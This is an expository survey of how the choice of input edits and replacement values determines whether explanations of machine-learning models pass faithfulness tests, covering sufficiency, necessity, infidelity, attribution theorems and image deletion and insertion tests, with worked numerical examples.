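# How the choice of input edits decides whether an explanation of a model passes its test

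## How an explanation is tested by editing the input

A machine-learning model's output comes without a reason attached. An explanation is a statement of which parts of the input, or which parts of the model, led to that output. Doctors, auditors and developers use explanations to decide whether to rely on a model or how to repair it, so it matters whether the explanations are true. Researchers usually test an explanation by editing the input, running the model again, and checking whether the new output is the one the explanation implies. The edited inputs they use, together with how often they draw each one, form the perturbation neighborhood. The same explanation can pass the test in one neighborhood and fail it in another.

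### Four kinds of explanation

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates several kinds of explanation with one fact-checking example. A model reads the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, reads a passage of evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. An attribution scores each word by importance, with high scores here for "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A rationale selects part of the input without scoring it, such as the phrases "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". A self-explanation is the model's own account in words, perhaps that the riots happened in Los Angeles County, which has more residents than any other American county. Researchers who look inside the network might instead propose a circuit, a subset of its components that carries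 out a particular behavior. Here it could be a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that match the county in the evidence to the county in the claim.

Any of these explanations can convince readers without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is and "faithfulness" for how accurately it represents what the model does. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible-looking explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

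An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Self-explanations carry a similar risk. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found a language model's explanation of its answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

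### Why testers edit the input

Nobody can check an explanation against the true cause of a model's output, because nobody can observe that cause. An engineer can print every weight and activation, but those numbers alone are not an explanation. Sun concludes that researchers have to use proxies, each with its own assumptions. Human graders don't solve the problem. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, someone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them, and for the same reason nobody can write a set of correct explanations to grade against.

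Testers usually turn an explanation into a prediction about how the model will behave on other inputs, because they can observe that behavior. If a heat-map marks certain words as decisive, then erasing them should change the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) generalizes this idea by proposing that an observer who has read a faithful explanation should get better at predicting what the model will do on related inputs. The prediction must also be one that could turn out false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition on any check, since a check that no result could fail would support nearly any explanation.

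Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the method suits language models. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and deleting a comma can change an answer, so a changed output may have nothing to do with the words the tester meant to study. A model may also still assign a sentiment to a review after the tester has removed every word that expresses one. Testers can measure the first two effects by repeating runs and by making edits that should not matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that the third effect can count as a finding, because if the output stays the same without the cited words, the explanation that cited them was wrong.

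Strict faithfulness is unrealistic because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it won't match the model on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree. One way they suggest is to measure it separately for different regions of the input space, such as neighborhoods of similar inputs. The measured faithfulness then depends on which region is chosen.

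### Sufficiency and necessity

The explanation "negative because of 'dreadful'" has at least two readings. The sufficiency reading is that the output stays the same as long as the cited parts of the input are kept. The necessity reading is that the output changes when those parts are removed, and the deletion test for this is called comprehensiveness. Both ideas are much older than machine learning, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces them to philosophers such as J. L. Mackie and David Lewis.

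One definition requires the output to stay the same as long as the cited words stay, but leaves open what else changes. The other removes the cited words, but leaves open what replaces them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) fills this gap by defining a set of features as sufficient only with respect to a stated reference distribution, which supplies values for all the other features.

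Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, do much the same for text. They call a set of words an anchor if the model's output stays the same in at least a chosen share, here 95%, of the edited texts that keep those words. In "This movie is not bad", which their classifier labels positive, the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor. They edit a text by replacing the remaining words with similar words of the same part of speech, so every edited sentence has the same length as the original. Whether a set of words reaches 95% therefore depends on both the model and this method of choosing replacements.

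### Three parts of a test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general description of such tests in three parts:

- a distribution ν, from which the tester draws comparisons, meaning edited inputs to set beside the original;
- a response rule ℓ, which scores how favorable the model's response to each comparison is to the explanation;
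- an aggregation rule A, which combines those scores into one number, usually by taking the mean.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation is A[ℓ(ω)], where each comparison ω comes from ν. The neighborhood is ν.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form, all of them for attributions or rationales, and show that two of the tests differ only in their neighborhood. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve, a test for image classifiers, both count a fall in the model's score as favorable and take the mean over their comparisons. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with the input minus the cited words, while the image test makes a series of them, in which the tester overwrites the top-ranked region of the image with random pixels, then the top two regions, and so on.

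Tests can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations of the same output, the tests rank the two explanations in opposite orders. To prove that this happens, they use a model with four on-off features. The model's score for its output is 20 with all four features on, 7 with only features 2 and 3 on, 6 with only 3 and 4, 5 with only 1 and 4, and 1 with only 1 and 2. The tests score three explanations, each citing two features, as follows.

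| Cited features | Score lost when only these stay on (sufficiency: lower is better) | Score lost when these go off (comprehensiveness: higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 |

Sufficiency ranks "2 and 3" above "3 and 4", and comprehensiveness reverses that order. The pair "1 and 2" comes last in both columns, even though these are the two top-ranked features of an attribution that gets the best possible result on another test, called infidelity. That test checks an attribution's numbers against the changes in score that edits produce, and this attribution's numbers (12, 3, 2 and 1) are exactly the losses from switching off each feature alone. The model is also well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score.

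Shanklin and colleagues attribute such reversals to the explanations themselves. A list of cited features can be read as claiming that the output depends on those features or that the features are enough to produce it, so a tester has to choose a reading before measuring anything. That seems right for this example, but it also means that the reversal has more than one source, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ both in the inputs they use and in which response counts as favorable. Isolating the effect of the neighborhood requires holding the reading fixed and varying only the edits.

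### A toy classifier

Suppose a classifier outputs "negative" if a text contains "not" or "dreadful" and contains neither "great" nor "superb". Otherwise it outputs "positive". It labels the input "not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and the explanation is "negative because of 'dreadful'".

| Reading | Edit | Edited text | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Mask the other words | "___ ___ ___ dreadful ___ ___" | negative | pass |
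| Sufficiency | Append praise | "not nearly as dreadful as expected, yet great" | positive | fail |
| Necessity | Delete "dreadful" | "not nearly as as expected" | negative | fail |
| Necessity | Reword the phrase | "better than feared" | positive | pass |

Each of these verdicts is correct. The word "dreadful" triggers the rule when it stands alone, and a word of praise overrides it. Deleting "dreadful" changes nothing because "not" still triggers the rule, whereas the rewording removes both words. One could reasonably object to counting the rewording, because it credits "dreadful" with an effect that required removing two words.

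A better explanation, citing "not" and "dreadful" together, would pass both necessity tests, but no choice of words passes the sufficiency test with added praise. Even citing the entire input fails, because the longer text that comes out positive still contains all of it. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in realistic data. Its simplest case is "great", which occurs inside "not great". The paper reports that in SST-2, a standard collection of movie-review text with sentiment labels, 21% of the items occur inside another item with the opposite label. The figure is high partly because SST-2 includes phrases cut out of longer sentences. If testers only delete words, the obstacle disappears and citing the whole input always passes, although such an explanation is uninformative.

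A neighborhood specifies how often each edit occurs as well as which edits are allowed. Suppose that a share p of the edits append praise and the rest mask words other than "dreadful". Sufficiency then holds in a share 1 − p of cases. A tester who requires 90% will accept the explanation up to p = 0.1 and reject it beyond that, even though the model and the explanation have not changed. At the 95% that Ribeiro and colleagues require, the limit is p = 0.05. Their own sampler would almost never produce praise, because it adds no words and would replace "nearly" with another adverb, so it would rarely reach that limit. A tester who looks for the single worst edit in effect replaces the mean with the minimum, and will reject the explanation for any p above zero.

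The choice of replacement also affects test results for large commercial models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families make a decision and name the three factors that most influenced it, then changed the factors one at a time. In one task, the models rated the risk of a prompt that contained several risky passages. Replacing the passage behind the first-named factor with one from a contrasting category of risk changed the rating in 71% of trials on average. Replacing it with another passage expressing the same kind of risk changed the rating in 31%. With this second kind of replacement, changing the second or third factor altered the rating about as often as changing the first, so the test no longer supported the models' ranking.

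A rate of 31% is arguably what one should hope for, or still too high, since the risk that the model named was present throughout. Whether it is a bad result for the explanations depends on whether rewording a risk counts as removing it. Switching between two kinds of edit mattered much less in a second task, matching clients with financial advisors. Blanking out the first-named factor changed the decision in 53% of trials, and replacing it with a very different value changed it in 62%. The three factors kept their order under both edits.

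*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026), a study of medical images of tumors, treats all results of this type as conditional on the edits used, and therefore as complementary evidence of what a model relies on. This is sound advice for interpreting a score, but it doesn't help in choosing the edits.

Testers choose from many kinds of edits. They delete or mask words, paraphrase the input at random, or search for the most damaging rewording. Some make a small change that alters the correct answer. Others ask the model related questions, or compare real cases, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) does when it pairs a patient's record with that of another patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk of diabetes. Testers also plant hints in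 prompts, edit prompts that real users wrote and, for circuits, replace activations inside the network. In nearly all of this work, the person who designs the test also decides which edits count. Shanklin and colleagues would rather base that decision on the setting in which people use the explanation, and they try this on the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. It is an open question whether the setting, or anything else, can determine which edits should count.

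## What theorems say about explanations and neighborhoods

Experiments can show that a particular explanation passes one test and fails another, and theorems can show when this has to happen and for which models. Most of these theorems concern attributions, because a tester can derive exact predictions from an attribution's numbers and compare them with the model's output.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a test that works with any distribution of edits. For each edit, the tester multiplies each feature's importance by the amount the edit subtracts from that feature, and adds up the results. This sum is the fall in the model's score that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the observed one:

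infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here s is the model's score, x is the input, φ is the attribution, and I is the amount subtracted. E is the average over edits drawn from a distribution the tester chooses, and lower values are better.

Suppose a model has one feature and the score s(x) = x². At the input x = 1, the gradient, or slope, is 2. The average slope between 1 and 0 is 1, because the score falls by 1 as x falls by 1. Either number could serve as the feature's attribution.

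| Edits | Infidelity of slope 2 | Infidelity of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change x to 0.9 or 1.1, equally often | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| Set x to 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving x to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.19, where slope 2 predicts 0.2 and slope 1 predicts 0.1. Moving it to 1.1 raises the score by 0.21, so slope 2 is off by 0.01 and slope 1 by 0.11. Squaring and averaging these errors gives the top row, where the gradient, slope 2, has the smaller error. When the only edit sets x to 0, the score falls by exactly 1, as slope 1 predicts, so the gradient has the larger error.

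A few large edits can decide the result. If a tester mixes the two neighborhoods, slope 1 scores better when more than one edit in 101 sets x to 0. This follows from the formula that Yeh and colleagues derive for the best attribution. With one feature, the best attribution is a weighted average of the slopes between the original input and the edited ones, and each weight is the square of the edit's size. An edit ten times as large therefore counts a hundred times as much.

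However, not every attribution has a neighborhood in which it is the most accurate. Between x = 1 and any other point from 0 to 2, the average slope of this curve is between 1 and 3. An attribution of −5 is further from that slope than an attribution of 2 for every edit in that range, so it is less accurate in every neighborhood there.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several standard attributions are each optimal for some distribution of edits. As edits to single features shrink toward zero, the optimal attribution approaches the gradient. If the only edit replaces the whole input with fixed values, an attribution is optimal when its predicted changes add up to the actual change in score, a property called completeness. If the edits remove random groups of features with particular frequencies, the optimal attribution is given by Shapley values. These come from game theory and divide the change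 in score among the features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which they could be added.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether explanations with low infidelity are more useful to people, in a study with 16 participants. Each image paired a picture of a bird or a frog with a caption. They trained one model that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption, and participants had to tell from an explanation which half the model used. Participants were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimized infidelity for edits removing one half of the image, and 47% to 53% of the time with three other attributions. Those edits removed the same halves that participants had to choose between, so the study supports matching the neighborhood to the question more than it supports infidelity in general.

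### Attribution methods as fits over neighborhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an explanation as a simple model g that approximates the model f near an input. Explaining f means finding the g with the smallest average error over a neighborhood of that input. They prove that eight well-known attribution methods all do this with a linear g, and that the methods differ only in the neighborhood and the error measure they use.

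| Edits | Methods |
|---|---|
| Add random noise to the features | C-LIME, SmoothGrad |
| Add noise of vanishing size | Vanilla Gradients |
| Multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Integrated Gradients |
| Multiply the whole input by a number just below 1 | Gradient × Input |
| Set random groups of features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Set one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion |

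LIME and KernelSHAP use the same edits and the same measure of error. They differ only in how often they draw each group of features. LIME favors edited inputs close to the original, while KernelSHAP favors very small and very large groups. In the x² example, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad both return a slope of 2, while Integrated Gradients and Occlusion both return 1, so widely used methods disagree about the slope.

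Han and colleagues checked whether which method scores best also depends on the neighborhood. They trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health factors, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then edited the features that each method ranked as least important. If the method is good, these edits should barely change the prediction. When the edits set features to zero, the five methods built on zeroing or rescaling did best. When the edits added random noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. A second dataset, of applications for home-equity credit, gave consistent results.

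### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that an explanation which fits one neighborhood well must fit another badly, unless the model is itself simple. Write ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) for the error of g as an imitation of f when an edit ξ turns the input x₀ into x₀ + ξ. Let G be the class of simple models from which explanations come. The distance between the model and this class is

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, 0, x),

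which is the worst error, over all possible inputs x, of the best simple model. Now suppose that an explanation g* has an error of at most ε for every edit in a neighborhood Z₁. The theorem is that there is always another neighborhood, Z₂, in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof takes three steps.

1. Search all possible inputs for the one where g* has its largest error, and label it x_adv.
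2. The error there is at least d(f, G), because g* is one of the simple models and no simple model has a smaller worst error than d(f, G).
3. Let Z₂ consist of points drawn evenly from the straight line between x₀ and x_adv. This line includes x_adv, so the largest error in Z₂ is at least d(f, G).

The number ε plays no part in these steps, so a closer fit to Z₁ offers no protection.

For the x² model, let inputs range from 0 to 2, let the simple models be straight lines, and measure error as the absolute difference. The best line is 2x − 0.5, whose largest error is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The tangent at x = 1, 2x − 1, has an error of at most 0.01 between 0.9 and 1.1, but an error of 1 at x = 0. The neighborhood from 0 to 1 is therefore one of those the theorem guarantees to exist.

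The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't show that verdicts must differ among nearby or plausible neighborhoods. The proof allows any input to serve as x_adv, and the size of the guaranteed error depends on the range of inputs searched. If inputs to the x² model range from 0 to 10, the distance rises to 12.5. If the tester admits only inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, it falls to 0.005. For a language model, the worst input could be a string of gibberish that no tester would use.

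The guarantee also concerns the largest error, whereas most tests report an average. Along the line from 1 to 0, the tangent's average error is one third, below the distance of 0.5. A tester would have to concentrate the edits near x_adv to raise the average to 0.5. The theorem also doesn't imply that the ranking of two explanations ever reverses. Shanklin and colleagues prove such reversals for particular pairs of tests, and the life-expectancy experiment shows them for particular edits, but one explanation can also be worse than another everywhere, as the attribution of −5 is. If f belongs to G, the distance is zero and the guarantee is trivial.

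As a partial remedy, Han and colleagues suggest using only methods that recover the model exactly when the model is as simple as the explanation. For continuous features, this favors adding noise over setting features to zero. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so at x = 1 an attribution of zero is perfectly accurate for the edit that zeroes the feature, even though the output rises to 1 between those points. The rule excludes some poor edits but doesn't determine how much noise to add. Han and colleagues leave the choice among suitable neighborhoods to the context.

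### Opposite behavior behind the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many attributions can fail even for users who only want to know about small changes, and who may not care if an explanation fails in a remote neighborhood. Such a user asks how the output responds when one feature j moves by at most δ. For instance, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. People commonly take the sign of the attribution as the answer.

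The result covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output at the replacement values. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's number depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, reports that of the standard implementations of Shapley values, TreeSHAP inherits the properties exactly and KernelSHAP only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

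Complete methods can give a feature the same number in two models that respond differently to small edits. For example, the models x² and 3x − 2x² both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with 0 as the replacement value, every complete method gives the feature the number 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of x², which has slope 2 there, and lowers the output of 3x − 2x², which has slope −1.

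Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any attribution and any local behavior. Linearity reduces the problem to a single feature j, so their proof uses a model that depends only on that feature. The model has the chosen behavior within δ of x. Outside that interval, its outputs can be adjusted until its output at x minus its average output at the replacement values equals the attribution chosen for feature j. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to equal that difference.

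Therefore, no rule for reading the attribution can reliably tell a rising model from a falling one. A rule's worst-case chance of being right about rising models and its worst-case chance of being right about falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to telling whether the model responds to the feature at all.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

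- The feature can vary continuously around x, and some of the replacement values lie outside the interval of width δ on either side. A single training example outside it is enough when the replacement values come from the training data.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen local behavior with straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

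Linear models are an exception, because their behavior near x fixes their behavior everywhere. The gradient is also an exception if the user asks only about sufficiently small changes, because it depends only on the model's behavior within that range. The user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect a response of size ε to a change of at most δ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random queries detect it with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, without false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features at once, they estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. This method works because the user has stated a neighborhood, and the answer holds only inside it.

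The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network may be unlikely to behave in exactly the misleading way, but Bilodeau and colleagues also offer evidence that failures occur in less contrived cases. In a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases for a range of replacement values. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image results matter less, since few people use an attribution to learn what one pixel does.

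The theorem is less paradoxical when considered alongside infidelity. A complete attribution exactly predicts how the output changes when all the inputs are swapped for their replacement values, but this doesn't show whether it predicts the effects of small edits. Dropping the replacement values and requiring the attributions to add up to the output itself would not help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof using a model that always outputs 5. No feature matters to this model, so every feature should receive zero, but zeros cannot add up to 5.

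### When an explanation narrows down the model

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general extension so far. Suppose an auditor knows only that a model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees, and sees its output for one input. Many functions in the class would give that output, and an explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are, as a group, less able to fit random labels. This ability is a standard measure of complexity in learning theory.

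By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Changing such a function only in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there. Shapley values draw on a much larger part of the input space, but they are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Shapley values depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the original. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample using branches that none of those inputs reach.

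Gradients become informative when the model's slope and the rate at which it changes both have known limits, and Shapley values become informative when the trees are shallow. Instead of limiting how fast the slope changes everywhere, the developer can add a guarantee to the explanation that, within a radius r of the input, the gradient changes by no more than δ times the distance moved. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative even if the model's slope may change abruptly elsewhere, as long as the slope is bounded. The guarantee specifies the neighborhood the explanation covers, but someone still has to show that the guarantee holds.

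Günther and colleagues go too far for anchors, the sets of conditions that preserve an output in a chosen share of cases, when they conclude that explanations without such additions are meaningless to an auditor. An anchor that holds in 95% of cases is uninformative under their definition if the model could be a tree of any depth, but someone who draws a new input from the anchor's region will still predict the model's label correctly 95% of the time. The definition concerns which functions could fit an arbitrary finite sample, so an explanation can fail it and still support good predictions on a known distribution.

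*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns models trained on features that nearly duplicate each other, such as two measures of income. Equally accurate models may rely on different features in the pair, so a ranking that stays the same across those models must either be wrong about some of them or leave the pair unranked. The paper includes a computer-checked proof. Changing the edits would not remove this problem, even if everyone agreed on the neighborhood, because it comes from using one ranking to describe several models.

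### The width of a neighborhood

A guarantee over a radius r can be trivial if r is too small. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a neighborhood containing only the original input is easy to fit, because any simple model that gives the right output there has no error. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) extends this to small regions. If the output changes at most L times as fast as the input, a constant is accurate to within δ everywhere inside a radius of δ/L. For x² with inputs from 0 to 2, L is 4, so "the output is 1" is accurate to within 0.1 for all inputs within 0.025 of x = 1. This explanation passes the test without showing how x affects the output.

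Wider neighborhoods are harder to fit. The best straight line for x² between 1 − h and 1 + h has a maximum error of h²/2, which is 0.005 for h = 0.1 and 0.5 for h = 1. Halving the width cuts the error to a quarter without explaining the model any better, so a low error means little unless the tester also reports the width.

When researchers fit explanations to real data, narrow neighborhoods also contain few data points, so an explanation may fit those points but fail on others nearby. Li and colleagues tested this with neural networks on several standard regression datasets. They fitted linear explanations to half of the held-out data and measured their error on the other half. As the neighborhoods widened, the error on the data used for fitting rose steadily, but the error on the unseen half fell over some range of widths. Moderately wide neighborhoods can therefore give explanations that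 predict the model's outputs on new inputs better than narrow ones do.

Their theory accounts for this with a quantity ρ that measures how little the neighborhoods of different data points overlap. It runs from 1, when all m neighborhoods coincide, to √m, when none overlap. The error on unseen data is at most the error on the fitted data plus a term that grows with ρ. Widening the neighborhoods lowers that term but tends to raise the error on the fitted data, so the best width depends on the model and the data. This bound holds on average over inputs, not for each one, and for images the usual neighborhoods overlap so little that it becomes trivial. Data is also no longer scarce if testers generate their own edits, since they can produce as many as they like.

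Generating edits freely creates a different problem. Random noise ignores the relationships between features, so many edited inputs may resemble nothing in the data. Li and colleagues warn that an explanation fitted to such inputs can describe the model's erratic behavior on them rather than its behavior on the inputs that matter for the task. They therefore measure error only at real data points, using explanations made for other nearby inputs.

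## Deleting and masking parts of the input

Most tests of attributions and rationales remove the cited parts of the input instead of adding a little noise to all of it. An image classifier usually can't accept an image with missing pixels, so the tester has to fill the gap, and the choice of fill can change which explanation scores best.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularized the two standard tests for images in 2018. The deletion test has four steps:

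1. Rank the pixels from most to least important, according to the attribution.
2. Overwrite the top few percent with a replacement value, such as black, and record the model's score for its original output.
3. Overwrite the next few percent, record the score again, and continue until nothing of the original image is left.
4. Plot the scores and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the score fell early. The insertion test starts from the fully overwritten image and restores the pixels from the top of the ranking down, so a large area is good. If f is the model's score and Π(x, S) is the image x with the features in S overwritten, the two areas are

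deletion = Σᵢ f(Π(x, the top i features))

insertion = Σᵢ f(Π(x, all but the top i features))

Π depends on the replacement value. *READ* (2026), which tests explanations of video models, points out that insertion produces the same images as deleting the least important features first. This holds only if both tests use the same replacement, and usually they don't. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the standard practice as using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. An attribution's deletion and insertion scores therefore tend to come from different neighborhoods.

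### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, let r be the rationale, and let x∖r be the text without it. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

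sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model gives the answer "forest" a probability of 0.8. The probability drops to 0.3 without the rationale and to 0.7 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.5, and sufficiency is the second, 0.1. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues treat its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as five rationales and average the results.

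In their own trial, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. This may be partly because LIME, like the test, removes groups of words, which it does to build its attributions. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency sometimes ranked methods differently. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights did better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

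Neither formula specifies what replaces the removed words. They can be deleted, which shortens the text, or each can be replaced with a mask token. *READ* includes both options for video, either filling the removed regions with the clip's average color or dropping them from the sequence the model processes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing attributions only under identical edits, although which attribution scores best may still depend on the edit chosen.

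### Eleven replacement values

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50, a widely used classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and ran the deletion test on more than 2,000 images using 11 replacement values.

| Kind | Replacements |
|---|---|
| One color | Zero, a random color, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median, the image's own mean |
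| Noise | Uniform noise, normally distributed noise |
| Shuffled pixels | From across the image, from the local area |
| Scrambled frequencies | The strengths of the image's wave components, or their positions |

The ranking of the attribution methods on the deletion test changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted parts of the input. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could therefore make a favored method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

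They trace the effect to a cause that appears even in a linear model. For example, a model with weights (3, 1) gives the input (1, 5) a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. The plain gradient assigns the features 3 and 1. Gradient × Input multiplies these by the feature values, which gives 3 and 5.

| Edit to one feature | Average change from feature 1 | Average change from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | −3 | −5 |
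| Add uniform noise from 0 to 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Overwrite it with uniform noise from 0 to 1 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

Setting feature 2 to zero changes the output more than setting feature 1 to zero, as Gradient × Input predicts. If we add noise instead, feature 1 has the larger effect, as the gradient predicts.

Picard and colleagues also state that the gradient's ranking gets the lowest deletion score under added noise, but their proof has a sign error. When the weights are positive, adding noise between 0 and 1 raises the score. Editing feature 1 first gives scores of 9.5 and then 10, a total of 19.5. Editing feature 2 first gives 8.5 and then 10, a total of 18.5, so the reverse of the gradient's ranking gets the lower total. Their conclusion holds if the tester measures only the size of each change, not its direction, and adding noise and zeroing then favor opposite rankings. The example also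 doesn't cover all the noise in their image experiments. Their list of replacements includes noise that overwrites a pixel, and in the linear model that edit favors the same ranking as zeroing, as the last row shows.

Both attributions are correct for this model. The gradient gives the effect of adding one unit to a feature, and Gradient × Input gives the effect of removing the feature. The tester's choice of edit therefore decides which feature counts as more important, even though the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees nothing for a linear model.

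### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion rankings, which barely moved when they changed the replacement, is a misleading reason to prefer insertion. They measured how unfamiliar an edited image is to the model by the distance between the model's internal representation of that image and its nearest representation of a training image. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the model was trained on, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar.

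Their explanation is that insertion starts from an image with nothing natural in it, so the attribution that takes the fewest steps to produce an image that resembles the training data ranks first, almost regardless of the replacement. This is plausible. Using images unlike the training data doesn't prove that the insertion ranking is wrong, but it does make the ranking's stability weak evidence that it is right. The stability also depended partly on the model, ResNet50. On a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches, insertion rankings varied more and deletion rankings were as unstable as before.

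Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make the result depend less on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements and found that the rankings still changed with the replacement. They suspect that the earlier, more encouraging results came from replacements that removed too little information.

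A later experiment with the same kind of difference score found a smaller effect. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, compared their new attribution method with an older one, MambaLRP, on 1,000 ImageNet images and two sizes of an image classifier called VMamba. When they overwrote pixels with the mean color, the new method led on both sizes, by 0.28 and 0.09. When they used blur instead, its lead on the smaller model shrank to between 0.003 and 0.118, and they judged the two methods equivalent on the larger model. They had chosen both methods' settings with the mean-color test, on separate images. Integrated Gradients was far behind under either replacement, by about 1 to 1.6 points, so the choice of replacement mattered only for the comparison between the two closer methods.

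Picard and colleagues say a good replacement should remove the information in a region without making the image out-of-distribution. They measured how much information was removed by how far the model's raw class scores fell. None of the existing replacements did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information also produced images that were further out of distribution. With some replacements, ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence even when the image consisted only of the replacement.

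To fix this, they compute a separate replacement image for each model. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. They hold the strengths at the dataset's average so that the image shares some statistics with natural photographs. They then adjust the positions until the activations entering the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible, which leaves that layer almost nothing to base a prediction on. The resulting image is the same for every input but differs greatly between models.

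This replacement achieved a better trade-off on their two measures than the existing ones, which makes it a better candidate but doesn't establish that the resulting rankings are correct. Zero activations may also be unlike those the model produces in training, since even the training image with the weakest activations may be some distance from zero. And because every model gets its own replacement, comparing explanations of two models means testing them on different edits.

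### The out-of-distribution objection

The trade-off matters because a fall in the model's score has two possible causes. The edit may have removed information the model was using, or it may have produced an input so odd that the model's output no longer means much. In the deletion test, the fall counts in the attribution's favor in both cases.

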